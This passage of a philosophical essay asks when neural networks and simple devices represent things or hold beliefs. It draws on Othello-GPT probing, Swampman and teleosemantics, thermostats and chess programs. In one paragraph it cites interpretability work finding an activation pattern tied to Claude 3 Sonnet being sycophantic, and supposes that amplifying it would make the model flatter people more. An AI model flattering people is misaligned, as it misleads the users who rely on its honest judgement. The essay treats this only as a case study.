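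The label "empty" raises a similar question. Discs never leave the board, so apart from the four centre squares, a square is empty exactly when nobody has played there. The direction in the activations that the probe reads as "empty" is nearly the opposite of the one that records a move to that square. This may favour *nobody has played E3* as the content, but *E3 is empty* explains the legality of a move there at least as well. As with the frog's *fly* and *food*, nothing that happens to the network distinguishes the two contents.

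The network's internal board doesn't explain everything the network does. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. They suggest that the network has shortcuts for late positions, where few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves. Interventions on the internal board still worked in the second half of the game, reducing errors from 1.99 to 0.11. The network therefore seems to use both the shortcuts and the board.

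Yuan and Søgaard (2025) extended the result to other networks in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*. They trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They report recovering the board without labelled examples with up to 99 per cent accuracy, and found that the models had learned very similar board features. The original finding is therefore unlikely to be specific to one small transformer.

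### What a probe leaves unproved

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, sets out general tests for claims about what a network's internal states represent. She considers only subpersonal representation, so a network can pass the tests without believing anything. She proposes that a state represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform its task, and the state could misrepresent the property. She takes these conditions from existing theories, including Shea's, and doesn't claim that they are a complete theory of content.

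| Condition | Test | Result or prediction for Othello-GPT |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Train a probe and try it on new examples | The best linear probe gets 99.6% of squares right |
| Use | Remove the information, change nothing else, and see whether the output gets worse in the expected way | Predicted moves change to suit an altered disc |
| Misrepresentation | Correct the state in a case where the network fails, and see whether the output improves in the expected way | Correcting a disc should remove the illegal moves that depended on it |

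We can state the first test precisely. If *H* again stands for uncertainty in bits, the information that the activations *h* carry about a square *Z* is the drop in uncertainty from knowing *h*:

*I(Z; h)* = *H(Z)* − *H(Z|h)*

A probe's average loss, a measure of how far its probabilities are from the truth, can't be lower than *H(Z|h)*. Subtracting the loss from *H(Z)* therefore gives a minimum for the information. If a square is equally likely to be mine, yours or empty, *H(Z)* is 1.58 bits, and a probe with a loss of 0.1 bits shows that the activations carry at least 1.48 bits about it. (The measure *R* would not count this information, because the moves in the input already determine the board.)

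A probe alone doesn't show that any later layer uses this information. It also doesn't show which of several correlated properties the state represents, since a probe for one will partly succeed if the state carries information about another. A probe's failure doesn't show that the information is missing, either. The linear probes for colour failed because they were trained to detect the wrong property.

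Harding requires the output to get worse "in an expected way" because damaging a network usually makes it worse at something. Suppose a language model continues "the man with the children" with "is" 99 per cent of the time and "are" 1 per cent. If we remove its information about whether the subject is singular, the two words should become about equally likely. If the model switches to "was" instead, we have probably damaged something else.

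The intervention should also leave other properties unchanged, which is hard to guarantee. The Othello experiments do fairly well here, although they replace information about a square instead of removing it. If the interventions had disturbed the network's representation of many other squares, its predictions would not have matched the altered boards so closely. They could still have changed its representation of squares that didn't affect any legal move without raising the error counts.

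### A disc of the wrong colour

Suppose that Black has opened at C5, capturing D5. On White's turn, the probe still reads D5 as "mine", and the network rates B5 highly, although it is an illegal move. There are at least two possible explanations. The activations may misrepresent the board, or the probe may misread the activations.

Harding's third test can help us decide. We push the activations towards the correct reading, in which D5 belongs to the opponent, and keep the readings for the other squares unchanged. If C6 then becomes more likely and B5, D3 and F5 become less likely, the error about D5 caused the bad prediction. If the predictions stay the same, the probe may have misread the activations, or something else may have led the network to predict B5.

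The activations are wrong because of how the later layers use them, not because of the probe's output. Those layers use them as if D5 were White's, which helps the network pick legal moves only if D5 is White's, and it isn't. Training adjusted the network to pick legal moves, so it sets a standard that the activations fail to meet. This doesn't require the network to believe that D5 is White's, or anyone to have intended its activations to represent D5.

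Harding's test gives an odd result when an error is harmless. Suppose the network encodes a disc incorrectly, but that disc doesn't affect which moves are legal this turn. Correcting the error wouldn't improve the predictions, so her definition, taken literally, implies that the state doesn't misrepresent the disc. But she also says that incorrect representations typically, though not always, make performance worse. Allowing for harmless misrepresentations seems better, because the same error would produce illegal moves in a position where the disc mattered.

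Errors can also come from the input. Suppose someone copying out a real game writes C5 when Black played E3. D5 is then white on the table, but the network correctly computes that it would be black after C5. Harding notes that theorists like Neander usually deny that a state misrepresents when only the environment is at fault. Othello-GPT's training provides another reason to deny that the activations misrepresent D5, because it gave them a function concerning the game in the transcript, not one on a table.

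### Is the third condition needed?

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) weakens Harding's third condition. The weaker version is met if researchers can insert information into a state and predictably make the network mistake one input for another. The Othello interventions already do something very similar, so this version adds little to the test for use.

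Others would drop the condition. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) calls the condition redundant for its purposes, and *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that representation and misrepresentation don't explain anything by themselves, so a test for representation needn't mention misrepresentation. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, thinks that a good theory of content should allow for the possibility of error, but that this possibility doesn't help determine what the content is.

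One of Chalmers's examples suggests a use for it, though. Researchers studying the language model Claude 3 Sonnet found a pattern in its activations that appeared when the model was being sycophantic. Chalmers points out that a model can be sycophantic without having the concept of sycophancy, so the pattern may be closer to a character trait. If strengthening the pattern also made the model flatter people more, the pattern would carry information about sycophancy and affect behaviour. It still might not represent anything, because there may be nothing for it to be wrong about, whereas the state for D5 can be wrong about D5.

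### Contents and attitudes

Chalmers observes that most theories of content rely on information (what a state correlates with), use (what the state makes the system do), or both. He thinks information works well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy. Use does better with those but often leaves the content indeterminate. A probe tests for information and an intervention tests for use, so he considers the two together stronger evidence about Othello-GPT than a probe alone.

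Chalmers is mainly interested in what he calls propositional interpretability, which means explaining AI systems by their attitudes to propositions. A proposition is something that can be true or false, such as *it will rain today*, and one can believe it, want it or suppose it. Which attitude a system has can matter a great deal. For example, an AI system might represent that a bank often denies loans to a certain group because it has learned that this happens, or because it has this as a goal. Chalmers wants researchers to build "thought logging" systems that record an AI system's attitudes as they change.

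Finding a state's content doesn't tell us which attitude the system has to it. An Othello program might look ahead by working out the board after a move it hasn't made. One of its states might then have the content *White has a disc on D5* when the disc there is black. That would be an error if the state's role were to record the current board, but not if it were part of a plan. When we said that Othello-GPT's activations misrepresented D5, we assumed that their role was to record the current board. That is reasonable, since the network uses them to predict the next move in the actual game and has no obvious use for imaginary positions.

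Chalmers says that Othello-GPT in effect has propositional attitudes that model the board. He allows for "generalised" attitudes, which don't require a mind, so his claim doesn't imply that the network has one. Nanda and colleagues write more casually of altering the network's "belief state", but their experiments would have come out the same if it had no beliefs. Chalmers also notes that probes are better suited to belief-like states than to goals. To train a probe for a proposition, researchers have to know whether the proposition is true, which is easy in Othello and much harder for most of what people discuss with language models.

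### What researchers mean by "representation"

Some disagreements about whether networks represent things arise because people use the word differently. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, compare its uses in philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, and distinguish three:

- A state represents whatever it carries information about.
- A state represents something if it carries useful information in a form that the system *could* use.
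- A state represents something if the system actually uses it.

The first use is common in machine learning, where any layer's activations count as a representation of the input. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), which uses Othello-GPT to explain probing, argues that if carrying information is enough for mental representation, nothing special prevents language models from representing the world. But this standard is so low that the untrained Othello network would also meet it, since its random activations preserve some information about the moves.

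Like other standards based only on correlation, this one also cannot account for representations that are wrong. Baker and colleagues give the example of someone wearing prism glasses that swap left and right. The wearer reaches for a cup on the wrong side, even though the visual system carries just as much information about the cup as it did without the glasses.

On Baker and colleagues' scheme, a successful linear probe shows only that information is in a usable form. The interventions on Othello-GPT support the further claim that the network uses this information. Even then, the content may remain uncertain, as it does for the frog, even though the frog's response to small moving objects certainly affects its behaviour. Baker and colleagues don't think the strictest sense of representation is always the best, because a state that doesn't yet affect behaviour may be important for learning.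 They also accept that a system could have representations in all three senses without having a mind or beliefs.

In a small, informal poll at a 2024 neuroscience conference, visitors to a poster reported which sense of "representation" they had in mind when they thought about representations and which they used in their publications. Some had a more demanding sense in mind than the one they used in publications, but none had a less demanding one in mind.

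Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, accept that engineers may call any internal encoding a representation, but object to moving from that sense to claims about what a model represents. They criticise the "Platonic representation hypothesis", which holds that large models come to organise information in similar ways because they are all approaching the same underlying reality. The evidence for it comes from comparing which inputs different models treat as similar. Landau and Keren reply that such comparisons can't solve the disjunction problem, because two models could agree perfectly and both respond to horses in poor light as they do to dogs. They also cite a 2026 study that corrected for chance matches, which become more common as models get larger, and found that much of the similarity disappeared.

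The same caution applies to the seven language models trained on Othello. Their shared features are good evidence that learning to predict the moves reliably produces a map of the board. But the features could be just as similar if all seven models tracked each disc's colour instead of its owner.

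## Devices with no history of selection

We could say that Othello-GPT's activations were wrong about the disc on D5 because we knew what training had shaped them to do. In principle, a network with identical connections could come about by accident, and it is much harder to say whether its activations could be wrong about anything. Philosophers usually discuss this problem using an imaginary man who also comes into existence by accident.

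In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined standing in a swamp when lightning strikes a dead tree nearby. His body is reduced to its elements and, by coincidence, the tree turns into his physical replica. This "Swampman" greets Davidson's friends, moves into his house and seems to write philosophy, and no one can tell him from Davidson. But Davidson held that Swampman can't recognise anyone, because he has never met anyone before, and that he means nothing by the sounds he makes.

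In *On Swampkinds*, Millikan (1996) explains that Davidson was concerned with Swampman's lack of a personal history, while she is more concerned with his lack of an evolutionary one. He has no ancestors whose hearts or brains could have been selected for anything, so his own heart and brain have no functions. She remarks that if his brain would make good soup, that is as much its function as thinking is. She concludes that he thinks neither truly nor falsely.

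The same reasoning applies to his other organs. Lalor (1998), in *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*, imagines having a heart attack just as an exact duplicate of him forms by chance. Both clutch their chests. Something is wrong with Lalor's heart, because it is supposed to pump blood, but the duplicate's heart isn't supposed to do anything.

### Four identical controllers

Swampman is hard to think about clearly because he seems so much like a person. The problem he raises also arises for Shea's recharging device, which compares its own position, *r*, with the charger's position, *t*. Shea also describes how the device could learn, by changing *t* at random from time to time until it happens to reach a charger, which fixes *t* at its current value.

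Suppose the charger is at 10, and imagine four such controllers that are physically identical, each with *t* set to 10:

- The trained controller tried other values, and kept 10 because it led to the charger.
- An engineer copied the second controller from the trained one, because the trained one worked.
- A programmer wrote the third by hand, after measuring the distance to the charger.
- The fourth came together by chance when an earthquake hit a workshop.

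| Controller | Content of *t* for Millikan | Content of *t* for Shea | Content of *t* if only present dispositions matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | The charger is at 10 | The charger is at 10 | The charger is at 10 |
| Copied | The charger is at 10 | The charger is at 10 | The charger is at 10 |
| Hand-written | The charger is at 10 | The charger is at 10, thanks to the programmer | The charger is at 10 |
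| Chance | None | None until it first recharges | The charger is at 10 |

The trained controller learns by trial and error, so the doubts about whether gradient descent is a kind of selection don't apply to it. The hand-written one has a function because its programmer intended it to reach the charger. Shea accepts such functions, even for a robot designed to find a power source and blow itself up. But he leaves them out of his account of where underived content comes from, because they depend on the designer's thoughts.

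Suppose an accident changes *t* from 10 to 7 in the chance controller, so that it always stops at 7 from then on. Shea argues that if the controller has never recharged, nothing yet settles whether it has failed to reach 10 or succeeded in its new job of reaching 7. If the same accident happened to the trained controller, stopping at 7 would clearly be a failure.

### What copying passes on

The copied controller has content even if nobody has switched it on yet. Millikan's 1984 definition of a function, which Schroeder, in *Monsters Among Us*, quotes in full, shows why. Roughly, an item *m* that belongs to a family of copies with the normal character *C* has the function *F* if:

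1. Some of *m*'s ancestors did *F*.
2. Among those ancestors and other things without *C*, having *C* went together with doing *F*, partly because *C* helped to bring *F* about.
3. This correlation helps to explain why *m* exists.

Here *m* is the copied controller, *C* is having *t* set to 10, and *F* is getting the device to the charger. The trained controller reached the charger when *t* was 10 but not at other values, which is why the engineer copied it. None of the conditions requires *m* itself to have done anything.

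If a copying error changes a controller's *t* from 10 to 7, the controller still belongs to the family. It is therefore still supposed to get to the charger, and its *t* misrepresents where the charger is. A controller that came together by chance with *t* set to 7 isn't a copy of anything, so its *t* doesn't misrepresent the charger's location.

A copy can have a function that its original lacks. If an engineer copies the chance controller because it reaches the charger, the copy meets all three conditions. The same happens in natural selection. A useful part that first appears by mutation has no selected-effect function, but its descendants do, because what it did helps to explain why they exist.

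### Does history explain anything?

Swapping the four controllers would make no noticeable difference. Their present electrical states turn the wheels, and these states are identical, so the controllers' histories seem to make no difference to what they do next. An objector can therefore argue that if content depends on history, it doesn't explain behaviour. Hundertmark (2023), in *The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics*, lists this among the main objections to historical theories, although he considers Swampman by far the most serious.

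The objection is right about what the wheels do next. But content is also supposed to explain why behaviour succeeds or fails, and Shea argues that without history there is no success or failure to explain. He imagines two machines assembled by chance. Catcher reliably catches moving objects, while Misser reliably reaches a little to one side, so that they glance off its hand. If doing something reliably were enough for success, a Catcher that an accident turned into a Misser would count as succeeding whenever it missed.

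History also explains why the trained controller has a mechanism that suits its surroundings. Its *t* is 10 because 10 led to the charger. In the chance controller, the match between *t* and the charger is a coincidence.

The objector could reply that running out of power is bad for any of the four devices, whatever its past, so we can define success as whatever would keep the device running. Shea thinks this is too open-ended, since almost any behaviour would help in some circumstances. He adds that a future benefit can't explain why a device behaves as it does. This second point is a good reason not to use future benefits to explain behaviour, but it won't persuade someone who only wants to judge whether the behaviour is successful.

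Millikan defends the role of history differently, arguing that a science needs kinds whose members resemble each other for a reason. We can learn about frogs in general by dissecting one, because frogs copy their genes from earlier frogs and selection removes most harmful changes. Swampman resembles Davidson for a reason too, since they have the same internal structure. But Swampman has no such connection to the rest of us, so she thinks human psychology doesn't apply to him. Shea objects that Swampman would fall off a cliff just as we would, because the law of gravity doesn't depend on ancestry. To explain why content should depend on history when falling doesn't, Shea argues that explanations in terms of content work well because reliable behaviour, suitable internal mechanisms and a history of benefit tend to occur together in nature.

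### Is Swampman too unlikely to matter?

Dennett refuses to take Swampman seriously. He says that if a cow gave birth to something atom for atom like a shark, a biologist would treat the question of whether it was a shark as a bad joke. Papineau compares teleosemantics to the discovery that water is H₂O. An imaginary liquid that merely behaves like water can't refute that discovery.

Millikan wonders, half jokingly, whether Swampman is possible. Biologists say that large molecules such as haemoglobin don't form merely because the right pieces collide. Physics might allow a decomposed body to reassemble if every particle reversed direction, but then Swampman's bodily processes would also run backwards, and his digestive system would turn its contents back into food.

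The improbability of Swampman is not enough reason to prefer a historical theory. As Shea points out, if the present properties of ordinary creatures explained their behaviour just as well as their histories do, the absence of swamp creatures would give us no reason to prefer history. The argument from improbability is also much weaker for simple devices. If only ten bits determined how a controller behaved, about one random controller in a thousand would behave exactly like any given evolved one. Evolutionary experiments often start with random controllers, so some of these may work by luck, and a theory of simple devices should account for them. The historical answer seems reasonable: their states acquire functions once selection starts to keep them for what they do.

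### How soon can content begin?

On Shea's theory, the chance controller doesn't need descendants. Once reaching the charger has fixed *t* at 10, that success helps to explain why *t* is still 10. If *t* later changes to 7, the device fails, and *t* misrepresents the charger's position.

Shea also counts survival as a source of functions, but only the survival of organisms, because otherwise too many things would have functions. For example, a leaking gas hose might keep leaking because the gas poisons everyone who comes to repair it, but leaking isn't its function. Yet he also says recharging gives his accidental device a function by helping it persist, even though the device isn't an organism. Our chance controller avoids this inconsistency because it learns. A version with a fixed *t* would have no function by his stated definition, however often it recharged.

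Lalor thinks a single act can be enough to give a state content. Suppose Swampman appears in the middle of waving away a fly. At first his states aren't about anything. But if there really is a fly, he follows it with his eyes and keeps waving. Lalor argues that this feedback gives the states controlling his hand a reason to persist, and that they are now about the fly. Swampman acquires other contents one at a time. He might get thoughts about beeches, for example, by asking a passer-by where to find one. Lalor compares him to someone who rides a bicycle on the first try, so that learning to ride and riding are the same act.

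This compromise is attractive, but the feedback probably doesn't explain enough. The chance controller would have changed *t* if it hadn't found the charger. Without a fly, Swampman would have stopped waving, but he would presumably still have been disposed to wave at flies. Schroeder thinks that if content depended on learning, an uneventful start could leave Swampman without a mind for hours or days.

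### Functions without history

Schroeder argues that historical theories have trouble with real animals too. In one set of experiments, surgeons redirected the optic nerves of infant ferrets to a part of the brain that normally relays sound. The ferrets' auditory cortex developed a map of the visual field, and the ferrets behaved as if they could see, though poorly. If evolution alone determines content, that cortex still represents sounds. If learning alone determines it, Schroeder says, a child born with a perfectly tuned auditory cortex would never represent sounds, because learning would have nothing to select. But a theory that accepts both sources can appeal to evolution for the child and to learning for the ferrets, if the ferrets' brains reorganised themselves through the right kind of learning.

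Schroeder would rather base functions on present control. If you use a saltshaker to show how a cyclist crashed, it represents the cyclist for as long as you are moving it for that purpose, even though nobody designed it to do so. Similarly, he suggests, a brain state could represent whatever some mechanism in the brain keeps making it match. Suppose all four controllers also have a sensor that resets *r* to zero whenever the device touches a wall at the start of the line. On this approach, *r* represents position in all of them.

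In *Teleosemantics without Etiology*, Nanay (2014) proposes that, roughly, a part has the function of doing something if doing it would increase the organism's fitness in the closest possible situations. Remote possibilities, such as one in which wiggling your ears kills approaching predators, don't count. On this theory, Swampman's heart has the function of pumping blood. Nanay applies the theory only to states that directly guide action, such as one that represents a cup's position, size and weight as you reach for it. Our controllers have no fitness, so to extend the theory to them we would have to replace fitness with something like staying charged.

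Hundertmark presents both theories with a dilemma, because they base content on what a system is disposed to do, which depends on its circumstances. Suppose someone puts tape over the device's wall sensor, so that nothing corrects *r* any more. If actual circumstances count, *r* stops representing position as soon as the tape goes on, so it can't misrepresent position when errors start to build up. Nanay's theory has a similar problem with an animal that has no others of its kind to breed with. The animal may be unable to increase its fitness whatever it does, but it still acts, and something must guide its actions.

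Schroeder and Nanay could say that the taped sensor still has the disposition but can't exercise it, just as a sugar cube wrapped in cling film is still soluble. Content would then depend on what happens in standard conditions, and we would need to explain why being taped isn't a standard condition. Hundertmark thinks the most plausible answer is that a taped sensor isn't working as designed, which would make content depend on the device's history again.

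Millikan's discussion of Swampman suggests that it will be difficult to define standard conditions without history, even though a disposition such as sugar's solubility doesn't need a designer. Swampman seems disposed to recognise Davidson's wife, but he would react in the same way to a convincing lookalike from Australia. We can't exclude the lookalike by appealing to the conditions in which Swampman learned to recognise people, because he never learned to. Likewise, nothing about the chance controller makes a bare sensor more standard than a taped one.

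### Optimised by what?

In the forum post *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, Abram Demski proposes that a thing means whatever it "has been optimized to reflect". For example, gradient descent optimised a language model, people optimised gradient descent, and evolution optimised people. Demski had argued that Swampman's thoughts have meaning too, because we can predict him well by assuming that they are optimised to match the world. James Diacoumis objected that nothing has actually optimised them, and that treating Swampman *as if* something had is taking the intentional stance, which is no longer teleosemantics.

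In response, Demski distinguishes two senses of "optimised". A thing is optimised in the historical sense only if something optimised it, so the chance controller's *t* means nothing at first. A thing is optimised in the structural sense if it looks optimised, so all four controllers have the same content. But in the structural sense, gas particles that drifted for an instant into the shape of "1+1=2" would also mean something. Demski regards this as a choice between two definitions, each with its own drawbacks.

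Diacoumis tries to give Swampman content without giving it to the gas by requiring a producer and a consumer that play the right roles now, whatever their past. The chance controller would meet this requirement, but the gas would not. However, he admits that without a history of selection, there may be several possible consumers and no way to say which one the state is for.

Other replies to Demski point out that the philosopher who imagined Swampman selected him. Most people who formed at random would have nonsensical memories, and the philosopher chose one who doesn't. This kind of selection literally happens with devices. An engineer who tries a thousand random controllers and keeps the one that works has selected it, and it now has a function.

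### When the records are missing

Suppose an engineer finds an unlabelled controller that always stops at 7, in a room where the charger is at 10. She can measure what *r* tracks and how *t* affects the wheels, but she can't determine from these measurements whether stopping at 7 is a fault. If someone trained the controller in this room and a fault later changed *t*, then *t* is wrong. If someone programmed it to stop at 7 and hold a door open, *t* is right. If an earthquake assembled it and it has never recharged, *t* is neither right nor wrong on a historical theory.

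If the controller has a history, *t* is right or wrong whether or not anyone knows which, so the engineer has lost only evidence about its content. The controller lacks content only if it never had a relevant history. She can rule that out fairly safely, because an accident is so unlikely to produce a working controller of any complexity. The design is also evidence of what the controller is for. A mechanism that fixes *t* when the battery charges would be useful for finding a charger but pointless for holding a door, so stopping at 7 is probably a fault. If she decides to use the controller to reach the charger, her purpose gives it that function from now on, as with the coin detector in Panama, and stopping at 7 is an error whatever the controller was originally for.

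## Thermostats and chess programs: where representation ends and belief begins

The engineer who found the unlabelled controller could ask whether it was in error without asking what it believed. The computer scientist John McCarthy thought that even simpler devices have beliefs. *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (McCarthy, 1979) describes a thermostat that turns the heat on when the room is a degree below the chosen temperature, turns it off when the room is a degree above, and otherwise leaves it as it is. McCarthy credits the thermostat with three possible beliefs, that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and with the goal that the room should be OK. In his view, it has no opinion about the weather or who won the battle of Waterloo, and no beliefs about its own beliefs.

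McCarthy meant this partly as a provocation, and he admitted that we can understand thermostats perfectly well without ascribing beliefs to them. But he thought it legitimate to ascribe a belief to a machine if doing so expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful if it also helps us understand, predict or repair it.

### What the design already explains

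McCarthy's house once became too hot upstairs. He wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed it was too cold there or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed the water was too cold. Neither thermostat was mistaken. A controller had "tried" to turn off the hot water but "couldn't" because a valve was stuck.

We can describe all these possibilities without mentioning belief. The thermostat's temperature-sensitive part is the producer in the smoke-alarm recipe, and whatever turns the heat on and off is the consumer. People keep thermostats because they make rooms comfortable, and turning on the heat helps only if the room is too cold. The state that turns on the heat therefore has the content *this room is colder than the setting now*. If someone hangs the thermostat in a draught, that state may misrepresent the room. McCarthy's two wrong guesses were about misrepresentation,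 whereas with the stuck valve every signal was correct and a later part failed. A plumber needs to know which has happened, and the design is enough to distinguish them. Millikan points out that a clothes dryer comes with a circuit diagram because the diagram describes how the dryer *should* work, which you need to know when the dryer breaks.

McCarthy also argues that thermostats are more alike in their beliefs than in their mechanisms. One may contain a metal strip that bends and another an electronic sensor, but both can "believe" that the room is too cold. We can make the same generalisation by attributing content without belief, since both have a state that is correct only if the room is too cold.

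A person who wanted to stop the hot water and believed that the valve was stuck would try another method. McCarthy's household turned off the whole system until the house had cooled, then let both floors warm up together. He says that the controls could physically have done this too, but lacked the knowledge or the will. So if we attribute beliefs to the heating system, we expect more from it than if we describe its design, and the extra expectations are wrong.

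### Dennett's degenerate case

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) argues that anything is a believer "in the fullest sense" if the intentional stance yields many reliable predictions of its behaviour. This seems to count far too many things as believers. For example, we could treat the lectern in his lecture room as a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, and we would correctly predict that it will stay put. Dennett excludes the lectern because we already knew what it would do and chose its beliefs and desires to fit.

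The thermostat is a slightly better candidate for having beliefs, but Dennett thinks it is about as degenerate a case as is worth considering. We might grant it half a dozen beliefs about the room and the boiler, but it has no concept of heat or of a boiler. Connected to other equipment, the same control mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. So he suggests it believes at most that *the A is too F*, where we can't tell from the mechanism alone what A and F are.

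Dennett then imagines improving the thermostat. He gives it an eye that can recognise shivering people, an ear so that they can tell it how cold they are, and enough geography to conclude that it is probably somewhere cold if it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December. It also chooses its fuel, finds the cheapest reliable dealer and checks the weather stripping. With each addition, the device can derive its states from more evidence and use them in more reasoning, and it becomes harder to use for anything except heating rooms. Dennett sees "no magic moment" at which such a device starts to represent the world.

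In a letter to Dennett, McCarthy (1986) argues that richer systems are easier to interpret, and compares interpreting a machine to solving a cryptogram. A very short coded message may have two sensible solutions, but a long one almost never does, because a wrong key that happens to decode one line sensibly would turn the next into nonsense. He thinks a reasonably elaborate robot will likewise have only one good interpretation in terms of beliefs and goals.

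This helps to explain why we can learn so little from a thermostat's insides, but its states may still have definite content. Dennett himself says that the thermostat's "belief" is about a particular boiler because someone fastened it to that boiler. A teleosemanticist would add that people installed it to control the temperature of a particular room. Like the coin detector in Panama, it could represent something else if its owner gave it another job. Its function can make its content fairly definite even though it uses that content in only one way. Dennett's improvements to the thermostat are therefore better evidence about when a device has *beliefs* than about when its states have content.

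### Which stance comes first?

Dennett thinks we need the intentional stance to discover functions, so he doesn't think function lets us avoid interpretation. According to him, evolutionary biology and psychology use the same kind of explanation. A biologist who asks what an organ is for assumes it is well designed and looks for a good reason for it, much as we look for good reasons for what people do. In a passage Millikan quotes, Dennett says we could describe natural selection without such language, but we would then miss patterns that help us predict things.

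If he is right, the uncertainties of interpreting people also apply to functions. W. V. Quine argued that two translations of a language could fit everything its speakers do and still disagree about what they mean, because a change in the meaning of one word can make up for changes in others. This indeterminacy is *holistic*, in that it concerns a whole system of meanings at once. Dennett thinks similar reasoning applies to beliefs and desires.

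Millikan agrees that biologists would miss important patterns if they stopped talking about functions, but not if they stopped talking about nature's beliefs and reasoning. Saying that nature wanted an animal to see, and believed that certain principles of optics would enable it to, adds nothing to saying that the animal's eyes are for seeing. Nothing in natural selection resembles an inference from one belief to another, so there is no system of beliefs to reinterpret.

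She accepts that some functions are indeterminate. A peacock's tail is a compromise between flying and attracting a mate, and selection might pull a sense organ between two slightly different kinds of information. The facts also don't fully settle whether a frog's state means *fly* or *food*. But these indeterminacies are local, so doubt about what the frog's state means doesn't extend to the functions of its heart and lungs.

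Millikan's tortoise example counts against another way of connecting the stances. Dennett described the intentional stance as a limiting case of the design stance, in which we assume that a thing has the best possible design. Millikan replies that tortoises are not very smart, though their shells are an excellent design that has helped them outlast nearly every other large animal. They can deal with most situations with a few simple tricks, so they don't need to notice much about the one they are in. So a thing can be well designed without being designed to reason.

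Millikan also asks why the intentional stance works when it does. Suppose you can see one corner of a sheet of paper, and the lines on it match the streets around a friend's house in Stockholm. You would expect the rest of the sheet to match the rest of Stockholm only if you thought someone had drawn a map. Likewise, a few sensible actions by an animal give us reason to expect more only if we assume that something, such as natural selection, designed the animal to act sensibly. She concludes that the intentional stance depends on the design stance.

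Dennett can answer that we have no neutral way to tell what selection designed. In his example, snails with a parasite that castrates them may die out, taking the parasite with them, instead of evolving the best response that one might predict. He thinks we can recognise a good design only in hindsight, and only by idealising. Millikan's distinction between evidence and fact seems the right reply, since poor evidence about a species' history doesn't make the history itself indeterminate.

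Neither of them disputes that people designed thermostats. To find out what an unfamiliar thermostat is for, we may have to take the intentional stance towards its makers and ask what they wanted. That is a reason to credit the makers with beliefs and desires, but not the thermostat.

### The chess program and its queen

Dennett once heard the designer of a chess program complain about a rival program: "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because an opponent who knew this could expect to chase the queen around the board during the opening. Yet the program contained nothing equivalent to the sentence "I should get my queen out early".

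Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, describes several ways in which this could happen:

- The program contains the instruction to move the queen if it is early in the game. The machine carries out the instruction but never represents it.
- The machine considers moves by the least valuable pieces first, and moves the queen only if none of them scores well enough. But its scoring rewards aggressive moves, which are rare in the opening, so it gets to the queen too soon.
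- The machine tries to control the centre of the board by using poor tactics. Good opponents frustrate them, and then only the queen can protect its knights.

Cummins thinks it would be wrong in any of these cases to say that the machine *believes* it should move its queen early. A machine that merely carries out an instruction no more represents that instruction than a rubber band represents the rule that it should stretch when pulled. The programmer may believe that the queen should come out early, but that does not make it the machine's belief. In the last case, Cummins remarks, bringing out the queen is the *opponent's* goal.

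Millikan asks whether the computer's habit of bringing its queen out early follows logically from its design or is only caused by it. Her digestive system has the function of digesting chocolate mousse because that is part of digesting food, even though selection never favoured it separately. If early queen moves follow from the program in a similar way, the computer's design includes them. But designs also have systematic effects that are not part of them. Millikan imagines William, who belittles the achievements of everyone he wants to impress, and so insults them. We can reliably predict the insults, but he doesn't intend them. Bringing the queen out because of an opponent's tactics seems more like William's insults than like digesting mousse.

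The machine can still represent the chessboard. Cummins's program has instructions to record the position after each move, and it uses the record to choose its next move. If a fault leaves a captured knight in the record, the machine may waste a move defending it, and we can explain the mistake by saying that the record misrepresents the board. When the machine brings its queen out early, the move is bad, but the record may be accurate, and no other state of the machine need be false.

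### The marks of belief

Philosophers have suggested several features that distinguish beliefs from simpler states with content. Gareth Evans stressed that one belief can serve many purposes. He compared a rat that avoids a poisonous food with a person who believes the food is poisonous. The rat's state keeps it away from the food, but the person can use her belief to avoid the food or to poison an enemy, depending on what else she believes and wants.

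Stephen Stich used inference to separate beliefs from what he called *subdoxastic* states, which contribute to our beliefs without being beliefs themselves. Suppose a linguist believes that if English has a certain grammatical rule, then Noam Chomsky is mistaken. The part of her brain that processes language may use that rule whenever someone speaks to her, but she doesn't conclude that Chomsky is mistaken. The information helps her understand sentences and is unavailable for anything else. Stich also pointed out that we can usually become conscious of our beliefs but not of subdoxastic states.

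Cummins likewise requires a belief to be available as a premise in reasoning, and adds that it must be open to assessment against evidence. He illustrates the first requirement with two ways of repairing an appliance. A novice remembers that appliances don't start if they are unplugged, and infers that she should check the plug. An expert system might simply follow the rule "if it doesn't start, check the plug". Because the novice has to work out what to do, she is slower than the system and makes different kinds of mistakes.

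Another proposed mark of belief is that a believer has separate states for facts and for goals, whereas the frog's state X seems to combine the two. A belief alone doesn't determine what you do, because that also depends on what you want.

Millikan treats sensitivity to wide context as the mark of rationality. A rational animal can respond to the same immediate situation in different but reliably helpful ways, depending on what else is going on.

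The table shows the results of applying these tests to the thermostat, the chess machine's record of the board, and its habit of moving the queen early, assuming that the machine has this habit without representing it.

| Mark of belief | Thermostat's "too cold" state | Chess machine's record of the board | Habit of moving the queen early |
|---|---|---|---|
| One state serves many purposes | No, it only controls the heat | Yes, but only within chess | No |
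| Available for inference | No | To some extent, when the machine works out what could follow from a move | No |
| Open to assessment by evidence | No, it changes with the temperature but nothing weighs evidence | Only if the machine can check or correct it | No |
| Separate from goals | No, although the dial stores the desired temperature separately | Yes, other states or instructions determine which positions to aim for | No, it only produces moves |
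| Sensitive to wide context | No, it heats an empty house with the windows open | Its effects depend on the whole board, but on nothing outside the game | Very little |

These marks of belief come in degrees, as the thermostat shows. A dial set to 20 and a sensor reading of 17 are separate states that turn on the heat only in combination. But the reading can combine with only one kind of goal, and always through the same simple comparison.

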